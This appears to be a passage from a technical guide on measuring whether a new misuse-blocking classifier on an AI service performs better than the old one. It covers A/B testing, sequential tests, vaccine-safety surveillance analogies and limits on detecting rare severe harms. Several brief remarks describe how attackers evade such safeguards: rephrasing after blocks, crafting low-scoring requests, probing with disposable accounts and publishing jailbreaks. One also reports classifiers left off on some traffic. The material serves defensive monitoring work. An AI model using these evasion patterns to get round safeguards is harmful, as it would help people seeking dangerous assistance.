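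Running two models on everything can be expensive. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (Das, Lee and Sinha, 2024) puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars for one experiment platform at Amazon. Das, Lee and Sinha instead ran both models on 10 to 70 page views per product to estimate how often the outputs differed. Across 37 experiments, this cut the average standard error by 36%, about as much as collecting 2.5 times the data would. Sampling like this wouldn't work on the invented service, because 70 random conversations would have only about a one in four chance of including a disagreement.

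If the staff can run the new classifier only in its own arm, they won't know which accounts in the old arm would have triggered. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) handles this situation at Airbnb by reweighting the control group to resemble the untriggered part of the treatment group, then using the difference between the two as a CUPED covariate. This reduced the variance by a factor of 60 in one real experiment. The method assumes that the change has no effect on untriggered users and that the reweighting makes the groups comparable, so it is a fallback for when double scoring is impossible.

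#### When a block changes who triggers

Users react to blocks, and their reactions can make the two triggered groups different. Suppose 10,000 people in each arm send a first request that only the old classifier flags. In the new arm they get an answer. In the old arm they are blocked, and 3,000 rephrase the request in a new conversation. The old classifier alone flags 1,500 of those new conversations. The old arm then has 11,500 triggered conversations while the new arm has 10,000, and the extra ones all come from people persistent enough to try again.

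The staff can avoid this by counting each account from the first time the two classifiers disagree about it. Until then, the classifiers have made the same decisions about the account, so its arm should have almost no influence on whether it reaches that point. Everything the account does afterwards counts, whether or not the classifiers disagree about it again. The count has to begin when the experiment does, because if the staff restart it at a later stage with the same accounts in each arm, earlier blocks will already have influenced which accounts come back.

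*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) reports that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments used to be biased. In one, LinkedIn tested a better job-recommendation algorithm on people who weren't actively looking for work. The algorithm made some of them browse more jobs, so the software reclassified them as active job seekers and removed them from the experiment.

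The staff can check the split of triggered accounts the same way they check the original split. If accounts are assigned evenly, 133,000 triggered accounts in one arm and 131,000 in the other would be a warning sign, because chance produces a gap that large in only about one in 10,000 experiments. The staff can also compare the untriggered accounts in the two arms, which should show no difference.

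#### Why it helps less with misses

Triggered analysis removes little noise from a count of misses. Nearly all of the 9.96 million conversations that neither classifier flags are harmless, so they add nothing to the count in either arm. The only misses outside the disagreement set are the 5 a day that both classifiers let through.

With an even split, the old arm has about 10 misses a day and the new arm 5, so the variance of the difference is 15. Leaving out the shared misses reduces it to 10. This one-third reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than the sixteenfold reduction for abandonment. The paired comparison from the shadow run is still better, because it includes every harmful disagreement, whichever arm the account is in.

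### Replacing labels with probabilities

A surrogate outcome is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Instead of labelling conversations in every arm, staff could use a risk score to give each conversation a probability of harm, then add up the probabilities.

Pinterest does this for the share of views that go to a given kind of content, such as recipes or AI-generated images. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe the method. The calibration step comes first:

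1. Pinterest draws one sample from all traffic, giving more weight to items with many views and high model scores.
2. A language model labels the sample.
3. The team divides the scores into ten equal ranges, or buckets, and estimates the share of views in each bucket that belong to the category.

After that, an experiment needs no labels of its own. If c is the share of an arm's views that fall in a bucket and P is the calibrated prevalence of that bucket, the estimate for the arm is:

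prevalence = Σ c × P, summed over the buckets

The estimate's variance is about Σ c² × Var(P). If the sample were weighted by views alone, about 80% of it would fall in the lowest score bucket. Weighting by both views and score gives every bucket at least about 7% of the sample.

Measuring directly requires labelling tens of thousands of items for each measurement, and a bulk labelling job takes 10 to 24 hours. The surrogate requires no new labels, only one database query a day for each experiment and each segment the team wants to compare, such as a country.

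Xu and colleagues checked it on three experiments, with figures that they altered for confidentiality:

| Experiment | Direct labelling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| A, filter on category 1 | 3.61% to 2.91% (down 19%) | 3.81% to 2.78% (down 27%) |
| A, filter on category 2 | 1.32% to 1.01% (down 23%) | 1.36% to 0.87% (down 36%) |
| B, new menu icon, category 1 | 3.44% and 3.31% (no significant change) | 3.39% and 3.40% (no significant change) |
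| C, change to part of category 1 | 3.83% to 3.67% (not significant) | down about 4% (significant) |

The two methods agreed on direction wherever both found a significant change, but in experiment A the surrogate overstated both effects by about half. The paper states that all the surrogate estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct labelling, but the surrogate estimate of 0.87% is below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%.

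The team presents Experiment C as evidence that the surrogate can detect small changes. They calculated the difference between the arms separately for each day and tested whether it was consistently negative. This test treats the days as independent, but if the same users stay in each arm throughout, a chance difference between the groups will appear every day and look like a real effect. Experiment B gave no false alarm under the same test, but a single experiment is weak evidence that the test is reliable.

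#### When the score comes from a classifier under test

Experiment A filtered content using the same score the surrogate relied on, which may explain why the surrogate exaggerated the effect. The invented service would have an extreme version of this problem if it used either classifier's score in its surrogate.

Suppose the staff use the new classifier's decisions as a simple two-bucket score. Of the 10,000 conversations it flags, 90 are harmful, or 0.9%. The old classifier lets 4,000 of those through, so the surrogate charges it with 4,000 × 0.9% = 36 misses, plus 10 from the lower bucket. But only 15 of the 4,000 are harmful, because the old classifier has already caught most of the harm that the new one flags. Using the old classifier's decisions creates the opposite error:

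| Estimated misses per day | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20 | 10 |
| Surrogate from the new classifier's flags | 46 | 10 |
| Surrogate from the old classifier's flags | 20 | 88 |

When one classifier's scores are used to estimate both classifiers' misses, the estimate is correct for that classifier but too high for its rival, which makes the rival look much worse. The error arises because a given score corresponds to a different probability of harm among the conversations the rival lets through than in overall traffic. Better calibration on overall traffic wouldn't help, since both classifiers in this example are already calibrated exactly on it.

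The staff should therefore take the score from a third model and calibrate it separately in each of the four cells. They also need to recalibrate it after release, because attackers may learn to write requests that score lower. With the old calibration, measured harm would then fall even though more harm was getting through.

Calibrated predictions can also match the average outcome but still misestimate an effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used a language model to predict how often people clicked on Upworthy headlines. In the real data, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by about 0.12 percentage points. The raw predictions showed a drop of 0.045 points. Three versions calibrated against real clicks showed drops of 0.056 to 0.079 points, though chance could explain the remaining gap for two of them.

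Surrogates are most useful here for common outcomes, such as the share of blocked requests in each language that are ordinary health questions. If staff can collect some human labels from each arm, prediction-powered inference is safer because it uses them to correct the grader's bias in each arm.

### Strata and regression

The staff can also compare like with like, by dividing accounts into strata before the canary and averaging the differences within them:

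difference = Σ W × (new arm's average − old arm's average), summed over the strata

W is each stratum's share of all accounts. The variance falls to about 1 − R² times its original value, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the strata explain. With a single covariate, R² equals CUPED's ρ².

Suppose a fifth of accounts are light users, and 15% of them leave each week, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%. Light users are six times as likely to leave, but the strata explain only 5.3% of the variance because most light users stay and some heavy users leave. Stratifying would reduce the accounts needed in each arm of the service-wide abandonment test from 750,000 to about 710,000.

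For misses, the gain almost disappears. Even if flags from the previous month picked out 1% of accounts that produce half of all misses, which would be a very good risk score, the strata would explain less than 0.1% of the variance. This is because the old classifier's 140 misses a week are spread over 5 million accounts, so only about one account in 700 would have a miss in a given week even in the risky group.

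Regression can use many covariates at once, such as account age, country, product and past flags. The form that Zhang and colleagues favour lets the effect of each covariate differ between arms:

outcome = a + δT + b(X − X̄) + cT(X − X̄) + error

T is 1 in the new arm and 0 in the old, X is the covariate, X̄ is its average, and δ is the effect of the new classifier. The standard error should come from a robust ("sandwich") formula, because the ordinary one can be wrong here. Every covariate must be measured before the canary starts. Adjusting for the number of blocks during the canary, for example, would remove part of the effect the staff want to measure.

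Extra covariates may help more when the service alternates between classifiers by day, because the comparison is then between whole days, which differ for reasons such as weekends. Past data can predict a pattern that recurs every week, but not a one-off event such as the spread of a new jailbreak. Pankratev and Arora (2026), in *CUPED on Steroids*, calculate the most that adjustment can narrow the confidence interval in experiments of this type. With the values used in their simulations, this limit falls from about 84% to 67% as more of the variation comes from shocks specific to one place and hour. They also found that a model fitted and judged on the same data showed gains that vanished on new data. The staff should therefore use cross-fitting, which predicts each account's outcome with a model fitted on other accounts.

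### The floor set by the number of events

None of these methods creates harmful events, and the number of events limits how precisely anyone can compare misses. If the two arms have a and b misses, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about:

√(1/a + 1/b)

The number of harmless conversations doesn't appear in the formula, so logging more of them wouldn't narrow the confidence interval. In the 30-day trial with 3 misses against 6, the estimated ratio is one half, with a 95% interval from about one eighth to two.

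The same limit applies to more elaborate models. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) proves that when events are rare, a fitted model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not the number of observations. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) finds the same for tests of whether two variables are related. It also finds that these tests keep nearly full power when they use all the events and only a small subset of the non-events.

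The number of harmful events still limits precision when the experiment uses a surrogate, because calibrating the surrogate requires labelled examples of harm, even though the experiment doesn't. If the labelled sample for a bucket contains 16 harmful conversations, the estimate for that bucket has a relative standard error of about 25%, however much traffic the arms have.

The floor also applies to the paired comparison, where the relevant events are the 20 harmful conversations a day that only one classifier flags. Even if all of them are found and correctly labelled, the estimated gain of 10 a day has a standard error of 45% after one day, which falls to 10% after 20 days.

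The methods therefore rank differently for the two kinds of error. In this table, 1 is the most useful:

| Method | Effects of false positives on users | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered analysis | 1: about 16 times fewer accounts for abandonment | 1: a third less variance |
| CUPED | 2: up to half the variance for usage, about 1% for appeals | 3: about 1% at best, and needs past labels |
| Strata and regression | 3: about 5% for abandonment | 4: less than 0.1% |
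| Surrogate outcomes | 4: cheap breakdowns by language or subject, with a risk of bias | 2: only with an independent score calibrated in each cell |

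## Reading the results while they arrive

A bad classifier does damage for as long as it runs, so the staff should look at the canary's results every day. But an ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false alarm rate only if they run it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. A sequential test keeps its false alarm rate even if they run it repeatedly as data arrives.

### How daily checks inflate false alarms

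Suppose the two classifiers are equally good. Each evening the staff run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level on all the data so far, and plan to stop at the first significant result.

| Daily checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 30 | 28% |

Thirty independent tests would give at least one false alarm 79% of the time. The figure here is lower because each evening's data include all the data from earlier evenings. But it keeps rising with each test, and anyone who repeats the test for long enough will eventually get a significant result.

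Checking after every observation causes even more false alarms. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between identical arms and tested after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per arm. Two standard tests gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a sequential test gave none. Netflix invested in sequential tests because its developers kept rerunning standard tests to catch faults early.

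### Group sequential tests

In a group sequential test, the staff choose a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% they may have used by each point in the test. One common choice is 5% times the square of the share of planned data collected so far.

For misses, "data" means the number of misses, not the number of days. Detecting a halving of misses with an even split takes about 68 of them in a test run once, so the staff might plan four looks:

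| Misses so far | Budget used in total | Budget for this look |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| 34 | 1.25% | 0.94% |
| 51 | 2.81% | 1.56% |
| 68 | 5.00% | 2.19% |

At the first look, a split of 15 to 2 would be enough to stop the test, because equally good classifiers produce a split at least that uneven only 0.23% of the time. A split of 14 to 3 would not be enough, even though its p-value of 1.3% would be significant in an ordinary test. For each later look, software calculates the chance of crossing the threshold at that look without having crossed it earlier. The final threshold is slightly stricter than in a test run once, so the plan needs a few more misses for the same power.

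Spotify uses this method and points out that the looks don't have to follow a fixed timetable. If the staff skip a look, they can use its share later, and if they look only at the end, the test is the same as an ordinary one. But they shouldn't add a look because the results seem promising, since the calculation assumes that the timing doesn't depend on the results.

The staff have to estimate the final amount of data. If they stop short of it, some of the budget goes unused and the test is less sensitive than it could be. If they continue past it, they have no budget left for further testing. The calculations also become impractical beyond a few hundred looks.

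### Always-valid tests

An always-valid test needs no planned end and allows any number of looks. The usual kind keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here one hypothesis is that the classifiers miss equally often, and the other is that the new one misses r times as often. If the new arm has a share q of the traffic in the test, the chance that the next miss falls in that arm is:

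- p₀ = q if the classifiers are equal;
- p₁ = rq / (rq + 1 − q) if the new one misses r times as often.

The ratio starts at 1. Each miss in the new arm multiplies it by p₁/p₀, and each miss in the old arm multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The staff stop the canary if the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm rate.

#### Why 1/α is safe at any time

Think of the ratio as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on where each miss will fall. If the classifiers are equal, the average result of one bet is:

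p₀ × p₁/p₀ + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) = 1

The bets are fair, so no rule for when to stop can give the gambler more than $1 on average. If a gambler who stops at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, the average would be above $1. So the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which such a ratio has at most a chance α of ever reaching 1/α.

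The same reasoning limits how quickly the test can work. With equal arms, p₀ is one half, so a single miss can at most double the ratio. Four misses can bring it to 16 and five to 32, so no test of this kind can raise an alarm at the 5% level before the fifth miss. In practice it takes longer, because the ratio doubles with each miss only if the test assumes that every miss will come from the new arm, and a single miss in the old arm would then reduce the ratio to zero permanently. A test designed to detect twice as many misses in the new arm as in the old needs 11 in a row from the new arm.

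#### How long it takes on the invented service

The old classifier misses 20 of the 100 harmful conversations a day. The worst a new one could do is miss all 100, or five times as many. This table gives the approximate average time to an alarm, if someone finds and correctly labels every miss at once and the test uses the right value of r:

| New arm / old arm | Twice as many misses | Five times as many |
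|---|---|---|
| 1% / 1% | 88 days | 10 days |
| 1% / 99% | 39 days | 4 days |
| 50% / 50% | 2 days | 5 hours |

Take the doubling with 1% against 99%. Here p₁ is 0.02/1.01, or 1.98%, so a miss in the new arm multiplies the ratio by 1.98 and one in the old arm multiplies it by 0.9901. The new arm has 0.4 misses a day on average and the old arm 19.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows each day by about:

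0.4 × ln 1.98 + 19.8 × ln 0.9901 = 0.273 − 0.197 = 0.076

The alarm threshold is ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 39 days to reach. By day 40 the staff would typically have seen 16 misses in the new arm and 792 in the old one. This gives 1.98¹⁶ × 0.9901⁷⁹², or about 21, just above the 20 needed for an alarm. If the classifiers were equal, only 8 of those 808 misses would have been in the new arm.

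A badly chosen r can keep the test from detecting a real increase in misses. A test designed for a fivefold increase would usually fail to detect a doubling, because its ratio would shrink on average. One solution is to bet half the money on each possibility. The average of two fair bets is still fair, so the threshold remains 20. Detection then takes about 48 days for a doubling and 5 days for a fivefold increase.

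The staff can also apply the test to the paired comparison. If the new classifier alone catches 15 harmful conversations a day and the old one alone catches 5, the value of a test designed for that three-to-one split reaches 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 14, after one day of full labelling. It typically passes 20 early on the second day. An even-split canary would take three or four days to show the same improvement.

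Because one attacker can cause several misses, the staff should count only the first from each account or known group of accounts.

### Netflix's test for event counts

Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, describe a version that learns from the data instead of using a fixed r. In its default form with two arms, the bet on each arm before the next event is:

(1 + events so far in that arm) / (2 + all events so far)

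With equal arms, the default raises an alarm after eight consecutive events in one arm. It is good for detecting large differences but unsuitable for a 1% canary, because its first bet puts half the money on an arm that gets a hundredth of the traffic. For 16 misses out of 808, the default ratio is about 0.26, compared with 21 for the test designed for a doubling. Lindon and Malek's method also allows bets that start close to the expected split, which would be sensible here.

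Their test works when the rate of events varies over time, because it uses only which arm each event occurs in. If a new jailbreak triples the number of misses in both arms, the chance that the next miss falls in the new arm stays the same. The method Lindon and colleagues used for event counts compares the gaps between events and assumes that their distribution stays constant. That assumption is reasonable for a test lasting seconds, but not weeks.

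In one Netflix canary, engineers used the test to compare how often videos started successfully on the old and new versions of an app. Because Netflix receives an enormous number of these events, the test detected a fault in less than a second, and the engineers cancelled a release that would have affected about 60% of devices. In another experiment, on ways to pay at signup, signup rates varied over time, and the test could identify the better version in about one week instead of nine.

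The staff can use the same test to check continuously that accounts are splitting between the arms as intended. For appeals, *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* gives ranges that stay valid throughout an experiment, both for each arm's cumulative rate and for the difference between the rates.

### Choosing between the two families

Spotify compared the methods in a simulation with 500 people in each group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A single ordinary test at the end would detect that effect about 94% of the time. "Divided 5%" means an ordinary test with the 5% split equally among the looks.

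| Power | 14 looks | 56 looks | After every observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, correct planned size | 90% | 89% | Not practical |
| Group sequential, planned size too large by half | 83% | 82% | Not practical |
| Always-valid, tuned to the true effect | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Always-valid, tuned for a sample 50 times too small | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| Divided 5% | 75% | 62% | 40% |

Always-valid tests have less power because they allow for looks at the data that nobody takes. Their false alarm rate in the simulation was 1% to 3%, although 5% was allowed. With 14 looks, even dividing the 5% equally among them did slightly better. But group sequential tests gave false alarms 7% or 8% of the time when the planned sample size was too small, whereas a badly tuned always-valid test loses only power.

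The simulation somewhat favours group sequential tests, because every experiment in it had a fixed maximum size. Michael Lindon of Netflix argues that always-valid tests are better for canaries, where data arrive continuously and every minute of delay affects more users. Spotify largely agrees about canaries, and recommends always-valid tests for detecting large faults quickly in streaming data. Its own data arrive in daily batches, and it was still using group sequential tests in May 2026.

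At the invented service, crashes, delays and flags arrive continuously, and the staff want to know within minutes if something is badly wrong, so an always-valid test is the better choice for these. Abandonment figures arrive in batches from a known number of accounts, so a group sequential test will detect smaller changes. Either method can work for misses if the staff measure progress by the number of misses rather than by days, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to collect 68.

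Neither method automatically handles measures that keep changing for the same person. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* warns that standard sequential tests can give too many false alarms when each user's total keeps growing during the experiment. The staff can avoid this by measuring every account over the same period, such as the seven days after its first disagreement, and adding the account to the analysis only when that period ends.

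### Vaccine-safety surveillance

Vaccine researchers have the most experience with sequential tests for rare harms. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink combines records from several health organisations, and since 2005 it has run repeated tests on new vaccines, a practice called rapid cycle analysis. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 such studies published between 2018 and 2024, more than half of which tested weekly. Early in the programme, researchers discovered that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox raised the risk of seizures in young children, and doctors then gave the chickenpox vaccine separately.

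The Datalink's researchers first used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. It compares "no extra risk" with one specific increase, so it has the weakness described above and can miss a real risk if the researchers choose the wrong increase. Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to avoid having to choose. At each look, it uses whichever increase fits the data best. For k of n events in the exposed group, where p₀ is the chance of an event falling there if there is no extra risk, the logarithm of the ratio is:

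k ln(k / np₀) + (n − k) ln((n − k) / n(1 − p₀))

If k is no higher than expected, the test sets the logarithm to zero. Because the alternative depends on the data already observed, the ratio is no longer a fair bet and 20 is not a safe threshold. Researchers instead calculate a threshold in advance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that this threshold depends on the error rate, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each look.

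#### A signal from 20 events

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) reports a trial of the method on a known side effect, using data from nine sites. At the first look there were 20 cases, 16 in the treated group and 4 in the comparison group. With no extra risk, each case would have had about a 51% chance of being in the treated group. The threshold was 16 treated cases, so the test gave a signal at once. If we round the 51% to one half, the maximized ratio is 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47.

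On the invented service, with traffic split evenly, the equivalent would be 16 of the first 20 misses occurring in the new classifier's arm. That should stop a canary release, but 20 misses give only a rough estimate of how much worse the new classifier is.

#### Speed, false signals and comparison groups

In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied monthly MaxSPRT tests to records of more than 43 million vaccinated people, as if they had been monitoring from the start. The first signal for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) came on April 30, 2021, and the first for myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) on September 30, both before the Korean authorities took safety measures. The researchers also tested a bowel condition that vaccines were not expected to cause, and found no signal. The staff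 could include a similar control, such as login failures, which neither classifier should affect. An alarm there would suggest a fault in the experiment.

Rarer harms take longer to detect. In the simulations of *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, the most common detection time was two months for seizures caused by fever and six months for Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The system missed the increased risk of Guillain–Barré in 10% of runs.

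A signal can also weaken over time. Gandhi and colleagues describe a fivefold increase in Guillain–Barré syndrome early in the use of the shingles vaccine Shingrix that did not persist at that level. Early recipients of a vaccine may be at higher risk than later ones, and estimates made when an alarm goes off tend to be too high because the count often reaches the threshold partly by chance. The staff should treat an alarm as a reason to stop and investigate, and estimate the size of the problem from further data, such as a shadow run.

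About 78% of the studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed compared vaccinated people with past rates of disease. This comparison can mislead when recording practices change. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an older whooping cough vaccine that at first seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had been changing over time, probably because data collection had improved. A canary with a control group running at the same time avoids this problem.

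### Labels that arrive late or change

Staff may not learn about a miss until a user reports it or an investigator finishes a case. If labels take equally long in both arms, the likelihood-ratio test still works, but any alarm comes later. If labels take longer in one arm, the test can give a false result.

Suppose the classifiers are equally good and each arm of an even split has 10 misses a day. Reviewers confirm the old arm's misses within a day, but experts need ten days to confirm the new arm's misses, which are of an unfamiliar kind. The first 11 confirmed misses will therefore all be in the old arm. In a test for whether the new classifier halves misses, each of them multiplies the ratio by 4/3, so the ratio reaches (4/3)¹¹, or about 24. The staff would declare the new classifier better after little more than a day's worth of labels.

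An always-valid test normally treats the arm of each new event as a fresh, fair coin toss. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, explain that this assumption fails when delays differ between arms, because the order in which results arrive then depends on the assignment. They prove that the error in the estimated difference between the arms generally can't be a martingale (a process whose expected next change is always zero), however one defines the information available at each moment.

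One method divides each arm's event count by its share of traffic to estimate how many events would have occurred by now if everyone had been in that arm. It then calculates an always-valid range for each arm, using half the permitted error, and combines the two into a range for the difference. In a simulation with 200 random assignments, the combined range contained the true difference at every moment in 99% of assignments, against a target of 95%.

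Netflix used the method to monitor a canary release for out-of-memory crashes, which can take minutes or hours to appear, and detected an increase almost immediately. For rarer events, the method is slower than a simple likelihood ratio test. By its formula, detecting a doubling of misses when traffic is split evenly would take about 95 confirmed misses even with the best tuning, compared with about 53 for the simpler test. Part of the difference is because the method checks for changes in both directions.

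The method also estimates only how many misses the staff would have confirmed *by now*. In the example above, the new classifier would have fewer confirmed misses in the first week, so the result would be correct but misleading. It is better to make the delays equal by putting both arms' conversations in one review queue and hiding which arm each came from. The staff can also leave out recent conversations until nearly all their labels have arrived. The Vaccine Safety Datalink has waited 12 weeks for this reason. Jeong and colleagues instead reduced each month's expected number of cases according to how many reports normally arrive by that time.

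Labels can also change after the staff have used them. In Silva and Maro's example, one comparison case disappeared when researchers extracted the data again several months later. There would still have been a signal, because 16 of 19 cases were in the treated group. If a treated case had disappeared instead, the remaining 15 treated cases would have been below the threshold.

Silva and Maro simulated tests with equal groups and a 5% target for false alarms. The false alarm rate was 6.8% when one extra case was wrongly recorded as treated, and 18.2% when three were. They suggest raising the threshold by the number of errors researchers expect. Allowing for three errors kept false alarms below 5%, but if no errors occurred, detecting a doubled risk took an average of 78 events instead of 53. It would usually be more efficient for the staff to count a miss only after a second reviewer has confirmed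 it.

### Watching several measures at once

Sequential tests still need a correction when an alarm on any of several measures can stop the canary. Lindon reports that one Netflix canary may monitor hundreds of measures. The invented service's plan has eight, so the simplest correction gives each an eighth of the 5%, which raises the threshold for each likelihood ratio from 20 to 160.

Lindon recommends a less strict method called e-BH, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The staff rank the eight ratios from largest to smallest and find the largest k for which the top k ratios are all at least 160/k. One measure alone would need a ratio of 160 to raise an alarm, two would each need at least 80, and three would each need at least about 53. The method works however the measures are related, which is useful because blocks, retries and appeals tend to rise together.

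### Stopping for harm and declaring success

If the new classifier misses twice as many harmful conversations as the old one, a 1% canary compared with the other 99% of traffic has only about an even chance of raising an alarm within 30 days, even with perfect labels. Staff therefore need separate rules for stopping because of harm and for declaring success.

Lindon and colleagues use two such rules at Netflix. They stop and reject a release when the confidence range for the difference excludes zero, and accept it as close enough when the whole range is within a tolerance chosen in advance. This tolerance also lets them calculate the most data the test could need.

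The staff can start testing for harm in the first hour and accept more false alarms, since a needless stop usually causes only a delay. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 raises the permitted false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, but cuts the average time to detect a doubling in the 1% canary from 39 days to 30.

To declare success, they can reverse the likelihood-ratio test and try to disprove that the new classifier's miss rate is at least 25%, the old one's 20% plus the plan's 5-point margin. The ratio has to reach 40 to keep the chance of wrongly passing a bad classifier at 2.5%. If the classifiers are equally good, this takes about 600 misses on average, or 30 days with an even split. The fixed test needs 20 days for an 80% chance of passing. If the new classifier halves misses, the sequential test passes it in about six days.

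Even then, the staff should run the even split for the full week that the release plan requires, because abandonment takes that long to measure.

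## Harms too rare for a staged release to reveal

Some harms are so rare that no stage of a release is likely to contain a single one. Suppose the new classifier lets through one conversation in 100 million that gives someone serious help with a weapon capable of killing many people. At the invented service's full traffic, that would happen once every ten days, or about 36 times a year. A 1% canary lasting two weeks covers 1.4 million conversations, so it would contain 0.014 of these on average, and 98.6% of the time it would contain none.

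### What zero events can show

If each conversation independently has a chance p of causing severe harm, the chance that n conversations cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

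| Trial | Conversations | Severe cases expected | Upper limit if none occur | Limit compared with true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for two weeks | 1.4 million | 0.014 | 1 in 470,000 | 214 times |
| 10% for two weeks | 14 million | 0.14 | 1 in 4.7 million | 21 times |
| 50% for two weeks | 70 million | 0.7 | 1 in 23 million | 4 times |
| All traffic for 30 days | 300 million | 3 | 1 in 100 million | Equal |

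A clean 1% canary doesn't rule out even a classifier that is 100 times worse, because that classifier would also produce a clean result about a quarter of the time. Deployment Simulation doesn't help either, since its lower limit is about one case in 200,000 messages and this harm is 500 times rarer.

The rule of three works badly for comparing two options, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the canary has no severe cases and the old classifier, with the other 99% of traffic, has one in its 138.6 million conversations. The upper limits are 1 in 470,000 for the new classifier and 1 in 29 million for the old one. The new classifier looks 63 times worse, although the only real difference is how much traffic each one handled. Adding limits together also exaggerates the risk. Separate limits for ten kinds of severe harm add up to 30/n, while a single calculation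 for all ten gives 3/n.

Drug safety has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for estimating how common a side effect is when it was reported only after the drug went on sale. If 3,000 patients took part in the trials, the rule gives a frequency of up to one in 1,000, even if the side effect actually affects only one patient in a million.

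*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations. If the staff used the canary's limit in a forecast, it would predict 21 severe cases a day, and they would never release anything. The paper recommends starting from a best estimate based on everything already known, then updating it. Suppose that before the canary the staff estimate one severe case in 100 million conversations, about as firmly as if they had observed exactly that. After 1.4 million clean conversations, the estimate becomes one in 101.4 million. A clean canary should hardly change their estimate of severe harm, so any confidence they have must come from other evidence.

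### What the limit assumes

Even the weak limit of 1 in 470,000 depends on assumptions that probably don't hold. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see the claim that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The rule assumes that the staff notice every severe case. If they notice only one in ten, the limit becomes 30/n, or 1 in 47,000, which is more than 2,000 times the true rate. They also need to know that the classifier is running wherever it should be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Comparing classifier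 decisions could not have revealed this, because the classifiers made no decisions on that traffic.

The rule also treats conversations as independent, but severe harm probably depends much more on who is asking. The canary contains 50,000 of the service's 5 million accounts. If five of the service's users are seriously planning an attack, there is about a 95% chance that the canary includes none of them, however many conversations the other accounts have. If the rule is applied to accounts instead of conversations, a clean result shows only that fewer than about one account in 17,000 is dangerous, which would still allow about 300 across the service.

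### Late harm and patient attackers

Someone who gets help with a weapon may take months to use it, and investigators may take even longer to trace it back to a conversation. Suppose severe cases are discovered after six months on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. By the end of a two-week canary, the staff would know of only 4% of the cases that occurred during it. If they knew of none, the upper limit on the rate of severe cases would then be about 1 in 17,000.

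Delay also makes the record of known misuse hard to interpret. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page Anthropic threat report that includes real cases. According to the radio station WDBO, only one of the cases, a covert campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's newer and more capable Fable or Mythos models. That may be because the newer models have better safeguards, and Anthropic says those on its 2025 models were less strict. But people have also had less time to misuse the newer models, and investigators have had less time to detect the misuse.

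Staff can keep both classifiers' scores for as long as privacy rules allow. When an investigation confirms a case a year later, they can check which classifier flagged it.

Attackers may behave differently during a canary than they do later. They have little reason to adapt to such a small release. Someone planning a serious crime may also test the service with milder requests from disposable accounts, and save the important request until they have a reliable method. The canary would then record some mild requests, many of them blocked, and no severe harm.

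Once an attacker publishes a reliable method, the earlier rate of severe conversations no longer applies. If 1,000 people used the method in one day, the rate would rise from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that safeguards can become less effective after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so they recommend testing for as long as the system is in use.

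### Planting test cases in live traffic
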